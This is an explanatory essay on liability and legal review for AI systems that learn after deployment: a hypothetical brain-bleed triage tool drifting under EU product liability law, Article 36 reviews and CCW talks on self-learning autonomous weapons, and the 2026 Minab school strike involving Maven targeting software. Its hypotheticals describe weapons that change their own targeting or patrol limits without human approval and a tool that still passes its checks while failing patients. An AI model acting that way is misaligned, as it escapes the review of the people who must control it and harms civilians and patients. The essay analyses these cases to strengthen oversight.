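An injured patient's right to compensation comes from liability law, not the AI Act. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a maker could avoid liability by showing that a defect had probably arisen after it released the product. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) adds that product liability is hard to apply when a self-learning product causes harm while working as intended.

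The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with much of this. It covers software and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Matthias had treated such behaviour as a reason why the manufacturer could not be responsible.

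The time at which a defect arose matters less than it used to. If the maker keeps control of a product after sale, a court considers the product's safety until that control ends. Being able to supply software updates counts as control. Under Article 11, a maker can't rely on the defence that the defect arose after sale if it came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the maker's control.

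The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the maker doesn't comply, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If proof remains excessively difficult, for example because she would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions.

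Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. If a state is late, an injured patient can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who claim that someone was at fault, such as a hospital that used a system carelessly. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims depend on each country's law.

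### A missed bleed after nine months

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores each head scan for possible bleeding and alerts a radiologist if the score reaches a threshold, initially set at 0.35. The tool then adjusts the threshold at each hospital based on which alerts the radiologists confirm or dismiss. The technical documentation allows any threshold between 0.30 and 0.50, as long as the tool catches at least 90% of the bleeds in a monthly test on stored scans.

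A hospital in the EU buys the tool and starts using it in September 2028. The night staff are busy and often dismiss alerts about small bleeds, sometimes wrongly. The tool treats each dismissal as a false alarm and raises its threshold. By June 2029 the threshold is 0.48, and the tool catches 79% of the bleeds at this hospital, down from 92%. It still passes the monthly test because most of the stored scans show large bleeds. That month, a man called Jonas has a scan that scores 0.41, so the tool raises no alert. The tired doctor on duty sees nothing wrong and sends him home, and the bleeding leaves him with permanent brain damage.

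Under the AI Act, the company would argue that there was no substantial modification, because the threshold stayed within the planned range and the tool passed every test. The opposing argument seems stronger, because Article 43(4) exempts changes in performance only if the maker fixed them in advance, and the company had promised 90%, not 79%. Its case would have been stronger if it had promised a lower figure. Either way, the tool probably breaches Article 15, because learning from hurried dismissals is an obvious feedback loop. The company could have reduced the risk by having a second radiologist check a random sample of scans, including some that raised no alert.

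Human oversight would have done little for Jonas, because a radiologist can override a false alert but may not know when one is missing. The hospital could have noticed that the tool was raising fewer alerts each month if the company had shared the monthly counts.

Jonas would claim compensation under the national law that transposes the Product Liability Directive. He would have to show that the tool had become less safe than people were entitled to expect. The missed bleed wouldn't prove this by itself, because no one was entitled to expect the tool to catch every bleed. A breach of Article 15 would help him, because the court would then presume a defect. The company couldn't object that the fault developed after sale, since it could still update the tool. It also couldn't reduce what it owes him by blaming the night staff, because under Article 13 another person's contribution to the harm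 doesn't lower the maker's liability to the victim. This closes one of the gaps that Custers and colleagues describe, in which several parties are liable and all escape by blaming one another. The company may still try to recover some of the money from the hospital.

Next comes causation. If the company saved the scores and thresholds, the answer is easy, because 0.41 would have triggered an alert in September but not in June. If it didn't, the court can reason from averages. Let $s_0$ be the share of bleeds that the tool caught at first and $s_1$ the share it caught in June. A higher threshold only removes alerts, so every bleed that the tool would have missed in September it would also miss in June. Among the bleeds missed in June, the share missed because of the drift is then

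$$\frac{s_0-s_1}{1-s_1}=\frac{0.92-0.79}{1-0.79}\approx 62\%.$$

That is probably enough to call the link likely. The company could reply that the same tired doctor might have dismissed the alert, and a court would have to judge how plausible this is.

### Two objections

One objection to advance plans is that they cover only changes that somebody foresaw. Jonas's tool failed in a way its makers hadn't thought of, and the plan gave the company reason to believe all was well. Defenders can reply that unforeseen changes are supposed to go back to the regulator, and that a good test can catch a failure whatever its cause. The company needed to test the tool on recent scans from that hospital, with diagnoses from someone who hadn't seen the tool's output. It could have done this without predicting how the night staff would behave. Such testing isn't cheap, because it takes specialists' time at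 every site.

 Hospitals with few specialists would find it hardest, and they may also be the ones that rely most on the tool.

The reply works less well for a locked device. If a hospital changes its scanner, neither the FDA's plan nor Article 43(4) requires a new test, because the maker hasn't changed the device. Monitoring after release has to cover that case.

Liability comes after the harm, and money won't restore Jonas's health. The usual defence of it is that a company that expects to pay will take more care beforehand. This works if victims can trace their injuries to the product, which is easier after a large drift than a small one. Suppose the tool had slipped only from 92% to 88%. By the same formula, the drift would explain a third of the missed bleeds, so a patient without the saved scores would probably fail to show that it had harmed him. If fifty hospitals each saw 100 bleeds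 a year, the tool would miss 200 more bleeds annually, and few of those patients could prove that the drift was responsible. Saved scores would solve this, so regulators should require makers to keep them. Article 12 of the AI Act already requires high-risk systems to be able to log events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications.

Liability might also discourage makers from selling products that learn, and Custers and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal for shared liability could deter innovation. In medicine, some caution seems welcome, since a company can usually collect feedback, retrain the model centrally and test it before release. But a company can't escape liability just by freezing its model. If the tool becomes unsafe because hospitals have moved to new scanners, and the company could have kept it safe with an update, the company can be liable for not supplying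 one.

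## Legal review of weapons that learn in the field

States review their own weapons, because no outside regulator approves new software for a missile as the FDA does for a medical device. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review each new weapon, and the review works best if reviewers can predict what the weapon will do. Military lawyers have proposed ways to review weapons that change, and from 2024 to 2026 governments argued in Geneva about how far a weapon may change itself.

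### What an Article 36 review asks

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances", but leaves the procedure to each state. According to Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, reviewers usually ask whether any treaty or customary rule prohibits or restricts the weapon, whether it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is by nature indiscriminate. They also consider severe, lasting damage to the environment and how the law may develop. Reviewers may approve the weapon with conditions, for example that troops never use it in towns.

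Most states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States and Türkiye are not. The US has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since before the Protocol existed, while only a handful of states are known to carry out reviews. In September 2026, Ukraine said that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures and some parties have none, according to an automatic transcript of the Geneva talks (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

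A reviewer can learn most of what matters about an artillery shell from a few test firings, because the thousandth shell will behave much like the first. The reviewer also doesn't have to ask whether a particular target is lawful, since a soldier will decide that later. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets, so its review also has to cover distinction and the other rules on attacks. There is no agreed threshold for passing this part of the review. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required an attacker to have a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, and at least two states tell their forces to be reasonably certain. It is unclear how either standard applies to a machine. Some lawyers would require the machine to do at least as well as a trained human operator.

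If the weapon also learns during use, the reviewer has to judge behaviour that doesn't exist yet.

### Repeated reviews and their limits

Lawyers call a weapon's learning in the field in situ learning. Suppose an automatic gun learns that it hits moving vehicles more often if it aims slightly ahead of them. It has only become better at the same task, so few people would object. But the same process could teach it that vehicles are easiest to hit when they slow down at a crossroads, where there are often civilians.

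For all but the most tightly restricted systems, reviewers probably can't use the learning algorithm to work out in advance everything the weapon might learn, partly because the enemy will try to do things nobody expected. Many legal scholars therefore favour repeating the review at intervals after deployment. This fits the usual reading of Article 36, under which a weapon counts as new again if a modification changes its behaviour in a legally significant way. The same rule should apply whether the change comes from a technician or from the weapon's own learning.

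The obvious objection is that a review is supposed to come before the weapon is used. If a robot learns something on Monday and the lawyers examine it on Friday, it has been fighting unreviewed for four days. A field review can meet this objection only if it looks ahead. Let $w_t$ be the weapon at the time of the review and $\Delta$ the time until the next one. Let $R(w_t,\Delta)$ be all the behaviour the weapon has now or might reasonably learn in that time, and $L$ the behaviour that would be lawful in the circumstances in which the army means to use it. The reviewers then need good grounds to believe that

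$$R(w_t,\Delta)\subseteq L.$$

Reviewing more often makes $\Delta$ smaller, which leaves the weapon less time to learn something unlawful. But if it could learn an unlawful way of choosing targets in an afternoon, a weekly review would be useless, and the developers would have to restrict what it can learn. Repeated reviews are therefore lawful only within limits, which must be tighter when what the weapon may learn carries more legal risk. A gun that adjusts its aim by a few degrees could perhaps go months between reviews, but the robot at the depot would need them more often because it changed how it identified attackers every night.

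These limits also suggest when learning requires a new review. If a weapon gets better at its task without raising the risk of unlawful harm, the original review still holds. If the risk to civilians grows or changes in kind, lawyers have to review the weapon again. The gun may therefore learn to shoot more accurately, but not to fire closer to civilians than its first review assumed, even if that would destroy more targets. Learning to recognise civilians more reliably would also be welcome.

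This seems the right limit, but it is hard to enforce. A rule against firing near civilians protects only the civilians that the weapon detects. If the component that detects them is also learning, that protection can weaken even if no one changes the rule, so the component would have to stay fixed or be checked separately.

Reviewing each robot separately also takes a lot of work. If an army has 200 robots that each learn from their own experience, and a weekly review takes two working days per robot, it needs 80 full-time reviewers with access to robots at the front. The army could avoid this by giving all 200 the same reviewed update, but they would then be retrained systems, not systems that learn in the field.

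### Tyres on tanks

Time is a particular difficulty with retrained weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, discuss a scenario from a 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and autonomous weapons no longer recognise them as military objectives. A software update can fix this, but the enemy keeps changing its disguises, so the army may need each update within hours.

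In a hypothetical valley with 20 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, a weapon could receive either of two updates. Update A lowers the score a vehicle needs before the weapon treats it as a tank. Update B retrains the model on pictures of tanks with tyres on them.

| | Tanks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, before the tyres | 18 | 2 | 10% |
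| Old model, after the tyres | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| Update A | 16 | 24 | 60% |
| Update B | 17 | 2 | 11% |

Update A restores most of the weapon's usefulness, but most of the vehicles it would now attack are civilian. Update B still flags two civilian vehicles, but they may not be the same two as before, so it may be less harmless than it looks. For example, the old model might have mistaken excavators for tanks, while the new one mistakes lorries carrying scrap tyres for tanks. If there are five such lorries in the valley, each now has a 40% chance of being a target.

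Whether the army needs a new review depends on which rule it follows. According to McKee and Colclough, US Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, repeats that requirement for autonomous weapons. Army Regulation 27-53 is narrower. If a modification by soldiers substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion lapses and a central office must write another.

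Governments discussed a similar threshold in Geneva, in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), called for a review of changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. In September 2026 the United Kingdom proposed "material impact" instead, saying the term was more familiar to people who review weapons. At the same meeting, Australia said it could accept the group's paragraph on reviews as it stood.

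| Threshold for a new review | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Any modification (Directive 2311.01) | Yes | Yes |
| Substantial change in intended use or effects (Army Regulation 27-53) | Yes | Arguable |
| Significant impact on targeting functions or effects (UN draft) | Yes | Yes |
| Material impact on the same (UK proposal) | Yes | Probably |
| Greater or different risk to civilians | Yes | Only if tests reveal the problem with lorries |

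The UN draft covers update B because finding 17 tanks instead of 6 is a large change in how the weapon identifies targets, even if civilians are no worse off. The last threshold would spare the army from reviewing harmless updates. But nobody can know that update B is harmless without testing it on lorries full of tyres, and such tests are a large part of a review. McKee and Colclough ask at what point retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new review, which suggests that the American rules haven't settled the matter in practice.

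They propose three reforms. Lawyers in combat units could do preliminary reviews. Headquarters could review a base system and let legal staff in the theatre of war approve modifications. A faster central board could use AI to sort urgent cases from routine ones. The second proposal is the most promising, since it could work like a predetermined change control plan. Headquarters would approve in advance a type of update, such as recognising new camouflage on vehicles that are already permitted targets, along with a set of test images and a maximum rate of false alarms. Someone would still need to add pictures of whatever the new camouflage resembles, but staff in the theatre would otherwise only have to run the tests. A unit's lawyer would be quicker, but probably has no test images and works beside the commander who is waiting for the update.

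The army may keep using the old model while it waits, because failing to recognise a tank breaks no law. But soldiers may die from that failure, so there will be strong pressure to release the update before testing it.

If the weapon learns on its own what the tyres mean, there is no release, and so no natural moment to ask whether it needs a review.

### Whether a weapon may be unexplainable

Some opaque weapons raise a further doubt, even if they never change. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how a system reached its answers. The system may have been right for the wrong reasons, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and could go badly wrong later.

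Boothby doesn't conclude that such systems are unlawful. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds in national policy, with higher thresholds where mistakes would be worse. For a decision to use nuclear weapons, the threshold might have to be complete confidence. He also considers the reply that people make mistakes too. It is usually possible, though, to find out what a person got wrong and learn from it, which may not be true of an AI system.

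The governments in Geneva disagreed about whether weapons should have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The United Kingdom pointed out that predictability, explainability and traceability have no distinct legal meaning, although it wanted a weapon's behaviour to be explainable to those who decide on its development and use. Australia wanted weapons to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. Utrecht University, an observer, argued that the law already requires predictability without using the word, because an attacker can't take precautions or weigh civilian harm against military advantage without some idea of what the attack will do. It also suggested that states keep operational logs so that investigators could reconstruct what a weapon had done.

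The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter position in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), defending a paragraph that prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC says that this paragraph and the four requirements together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

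On that reading, the law forbids unpredictable effects, and opacity matters mainly as evidence of them. An army could lawfully use an opaque weapon that no longer learns if tests in realistic conditions showed what it would do, but not a weapon with perfectly readable code if what it learned made its effects impossible to foresee.

Boothby writes that commanders may assume the weapons their state issues are lawful within the limits the state has set. If a weapon has been learning for three months since its review, it is no longer the same as the weapon that was reviewed, and a commander who knows this can hardly rely on that assumption as much.

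### The clause on real-time machine learning

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The expert group had to agree by consensus on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Under the group's draft of December 2025, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", and this included changes "through real-time machine learning".

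The draft didn't define mission parameters, but the drafters presumably meant the limits mentioned in the preceding clause, which were the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks. If so, the term leaves out a good deal. Suppose an officer orders a weapon to attack tanks in one valley until six o'clock. The weapon would change a mission parameter if it extended its deadline to midnight, but arguably not if it learned to classify lorries with tyres on them as tanks, because its orders would still be to attack tanks. The depot robot was following its orders in the same sense when it shot the farmer.

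Other parts of the draft could cover such a case. The paragraph on reviews applied to any modification that significantly affected how the weapon identifies targets, without requiring that a person make it. The ban on effects that cannot be anticipated would apply to the worst cases.

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers at an online meeting in January 2026 also objected to the word "significantly". Another complaint from observers was that the draft only recommended legal reviews when it should have required them. One problem with "significantly" is that small changes add up. If a weapon moves the edge of its patrol area outward by 20 metres a night, no single change is significant, but after a month it is patrolling 600 metres beyond the line its commander drew. The clause could have required a comparison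 with the original settings, as the FDA does for medical devices. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep a simpler assurance, that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters.

States also disagreed about human control in general. In 2025 the United States argued that humanitarian law doesn't require it. The United Kingdom agreed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, but said that human control is essential for complying with the law. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", as Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*. Replacing "control" with that phrase would make little difference for a soldier firing a rifle, but a person can exercise judgment and care when launching a learning weapon and have no control over it a week later.

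On 3 September 2026, the day before the group had to finish, its Dutch chair presented a revised text. He had removed a paragraph on the manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons because some states objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty. He also said the text now used "material" throughout because terms like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. In the United Nations transcript, he says this while discussing paragraph 37(d). This appears to be the paragraph on mission parameters that Türkiye discussed the next day as 36(d), after the numbering had moved by one. The clause therefore probably came to forbid *material* changes without human intervention. Neither the chair's remarks nor Türkiye's show whether the words about real-time machine learning were still in the text.

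"Material" is somewhat better than "significantly" because it directs attention to whether a change would have affected the legal assessment. A 20-metre shift could be material if there is a school 15 metres beyond the line. But using "material" doesn't solve the problem of small changes that add up, and it leaves "mission parameter" undefined.

The group adopted its report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 in UNODA's list, by consensus on 4 September. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed. Several did so with reservations. Türkiye put on record that paragraph 36(d) doesn't prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within parameters that a human has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. It also said that each state would carry out legal reviews only according to its existing obligations, and that the text created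 no new ones. It opposed using the group's work as the basis of a binding treaty on these weapons.

### A mandate to develop an instrument

The CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, was next due to decide what to do with the text. At a preparatory meeting the week after the adoption, Austria regretted that a few states had forced last-minute deletions, but wanted to start negotiating a treaty based on what remained. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It said that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons may even reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

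Russia's argument would be stronger if states reviewed their weapons thoroughly. Existing law forbids attacks whose effects an attacker can't limit, but Article 36 leaves each state to determine whether its own learning weapon is likely to carry out such attacks, and many seem not to check.

By then more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reported that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New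 Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement.

The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 and gave the experts two years to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The United States and Russia had opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also quotes the ICRC as regretting a missed opportunity.

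The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others. Its working paper proposes limiting the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. These stay military, whereas a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. The limit would make learning weapons easier to review, because reviewers would have fewer kinds of target to consider and less reason to worry about what a weapon might learn about people. It would also have ruled out the depot robot. But it wouldn't protect the driver of a lorry full of tyres, who is endangered by a weapon meant to target only tanks.

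The CCW works by consensus, so any state can still block a binding protocol when the mandate ends. States that want a treaty could instead negotiate one elsewhere, and the ICRC counts 163 states that supported a UN General Assembly committee's call in October for negotiations. Governments banned cluster munitions this way in 2008, but the United States and Russia never joined that treaty.

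## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US target database still listed the building as a military facility. US Central Command (CENTCOM) had prepared its attack on Iran with the help of decision-support software, which recommends or ranks options while a person decides. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered this software, because officers formally approved the targets. Officials have since blamed old data, haste, staff cuts and too much trust in AI, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by mid-October 2026, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

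### What is known, and from whom

President Trump at first said that Iran had hit the school, but he gave no evidence, and a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the US responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a radio interview transcript. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts had also identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't possess.

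The death toll varies by source, and nobody has published a final count. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, and a UN special rapporteur used the same figure, according to a United Nations transcript. Iranian state media reported 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, later reported at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The research group Airwars compiled a public record of the victims' names and ages, which an Associated Press investigation later cited. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100.

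The causes are less certain. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, which drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. Those who described the Pentagon's inquiry spoke anonymously. Some had taken part in it and may well know what it found, but they could choose what to disclose, and outsiders cannot compare their account with the inquiry's report. The history of the building is more certain, because anyone can check it on commercial satellite images.

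### How a school stayed on the target list

The land had once belonged to a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's findings, says walls and new entrances separated the school from the military area by around 2017. Images from the following year show brightly painted buildings and a football field.

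In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relies on a Los Angeles Times report, says the database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

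The Decoder's headline describes "a note saying one was a school", but its article and The Free Press Journal say only that the analyst flagged changes. A note about new walls should lead someone to check the building again, while a note that it is a school should get it taken off the target list at once. It will be unclear which of these the military failed to do until the Pentagon publishes the note.

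The New York Times reported that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, because images from 2019 should show both the walls and the football field. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the people looking at them may have seen what they expected to see. In that last case, newer images might not have helped much.

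According to The Decoder, people had reviewed the building several times without updating the database. At least some of those reviews presumably took place in peacetime, so haste alone doesn't explain the strike.

Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners select long in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual procedure based on interviews with former military leaders. Reviewers recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack, and if they notice an anomaly, they can have computer vision software compare satellite images from different dates. This order seems poorly suited to catching outdated records, because the software is good at spotting changes but staff use it only after a person has noticed an anomaly.

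| Check | What it could have found | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the target database | The analyst's note from 2019 | Nobody transferred the note |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence | That the IRGC label was out of date | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Human review shortly before the strike | The walls, entrances and football field | Staff stayed confident that the site was military |
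| Software comparison of old and new images | The same changes | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Review by a civilian-harm specialist | A school in daily use | No specialist reviewed the site |
| Internet search | The school's entry in a business listing | Analysts missed it or didn't add it to the database |

Civilian-harm specialists map the people and buildings around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Officials told Bloomberg that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their teams by about 90% across the Pentagon, and that CENTCOM's went from ten people to one. Their review wasn't compulsory, so a full team might not have looked at Minab either. But the cut made a thorough review impossible. If a specialist needs 15 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, the work takes 250 hours. Ten people could do that in about three working days, while one person would need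 more than six weeks.

### What Maven does and what staff expected of it

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, radar and reports from human sources. Officers can plan a strike in a single program by clicking and dragging. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank strike options by fuel and munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Much of the work on target lists that used to take staff hours now takes minutes.

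It is less clear what Maven did with the Minab record. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites reports that the system adopted the wrong classification from the database. The Free Press Journal goes further, saying that Maven processed the site along with other locations and recommended it as a target for the first day. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but these were not necessarily the ones Claude suggested, and none of these reports shows that a language model picked the school. Albergotti writes that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list.

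Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, Hindustan Times reports. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

Jacovi and colleagues' point about specifying what a person trusts a system *to do* applies here. The staff trusted Maven to do something that its maker says it never promised. Their mistake is easy to understand, because software that draws on 150 sources appears to have compared them. Suppose an officer's screen shows "IRGC naval facility, confidence high". She may think today's sources agree, when the label means only that somebody was confident when they last edited the record. She would learn more from a date next to the label than from the word "high".

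Staff apparently took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound. This is close to automation bias, although in the usual case a person accepts bad advice from a machine.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that they have already found some anomalies, according to Zee News. This suggests that such a check was technically feasible, and that the Minab record may not have been the only doubtful one. It doesn't prove that Maven was defective in February, since companies often improve products that met their contracts. Staff may now rely even more heavily on the new check, without knowing how many outdated records it misses.

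### How much of the blame belongs to AI

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people. They said analysts had missed visible changes and public information, and that an AI system able to search more widely might have prevented the strike. Six months later, officials cited by Bloomberg named overreliance on AI as one of the causes. The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines. People failed to correct the record, and they also seem to have neglected some of their own checks because they thought software was doing them.

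It is harder to say what would have happened without Maven. CENTCOM would have started from the same list, with the same label, and extra reviewers might not have helped. Suppose four people examine a wrong record in turn, and each has an independent 80% chance of catching the error. They all miss it with probability $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. Now suppose that for one wrong record in ten, every source they consult repeats the mistake. The chance that all four miss an error is then

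$$0.1 + 0.9\times 0.2^4 \approx 10.14\%,$$

and a fifth reviewer lowers it only to 10.03%. It would help far more if one of them looked at something the others hadn't, such as a satellite photo from the previous week.

Maven probably mattered more through the number of targets. If an army attacks $N$ targets, a share $s$ of the records are wrong, and reviewers catch a share $r$ of the wrong ones, the expected number of mistaken attacks is

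$$N\,s\,(1-r).$$

The real error rates are not public, so the figures here are invented. If 1% of records are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, a list of 100 targets would leave an average of 0.2 mistaken targets after review. With 1,000 targets and hurried reviewers who catch only half the errors, the average would be 5. Ten times as many targets would then produce 25 times as many mistakes, even if the software made no errors. Maven made it practical to prepare so many targets so quickly, but the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming assault, and officials say this order shortened the time for checking.

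### What a commander has to verify

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so attackers with more time must do more. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must also presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not in military use. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military.

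The rule that a school must be presumed civilian applies only in cases of doubt, and the staff who handled the Minab record were confident that it was right. They could have followed the rule and still hit the school, so the duty to verify has to include looking for information that could raise a doubt.

How much an officer must check before a strike depends on the target. If a missile launcher appears on a road and may fire in ten minutes, an officer might reasonably act on one drone image and Maven's identification. A building that has been on a list for years won't move, so the officer has time to ask for a new photograph. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's general counsel's office, made this distinction to Bloomberg, saying that hurrying to strike targets planned in advance "just isn't the same thing", particularly if a country starts the operation by choice.

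No general can personally examine 1,000 photographs, so commanders have to rely on staff, databases and now software. Relying on software seems reasonable if the commander has evidence that it does the particular task well, and if someone checks what it leaves out. CENTCOM could have obtained this evidence before the war by taking 200 sites whose use was known to have changed, entering them in a copy of the database with their old labels, and counting how many Maven flagged. If Maven had flagged 10, staff would have known not to depend on it. If it had flagged 190, they could have depended on it somewhat more, knowing that it missed one outdated site in twenty. No public account of the strike mentions a test like this.

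A commander could reply that the building had been labeled as military for years, that earlier reviews had left the label in place, and that nobody had told him about the 2019 note. The law judges him by the information reasonably available at the time, so this defense might protect him personally. It is a weaker defense for the United States, because the same government held both the note and the database, and its failure to connect them is hardly an excuse.

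A similar failure occurred in 1999, without any AI. American planners meant to bomb a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade but got its location wrong, and NATO hit the Chinese embassy, killing three people. The databases that should have prevented this still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. But it thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible for the embassy strike, because another agency had given them wrong information.

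CENTCOM's leaders could try the same defence, but it would be weaker now because the Belgrade case and the 2020 audit had given the military reason to think its records could be badly out of date.

### The UN mission's finding and the American reply

In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the US reckless, not merely negligent, in failing to update and confirm the intelligence, and "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day, which CENTCOM denies carrying out.

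The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or in an attack on the IRGC compound next door. This doesn't show that the planners knew the building was a school. If the mission had found that they did, it would hardly have needed to argue recklessness. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the website Antiwar.com, says the US "intentionally targeted a school building", which is easily misread as meaning that the planners knew.

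According to the mission, the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which doesn't quite match Bloomberg's account. Both accounts could be true, since the old label may have made such a tip seem plausible. But a tip about a person calls for different checks. The planners would have had to find out whether he was there and who else was. Even if he was there, they would have had to weigh his death against the expected deaths of everyone around him.

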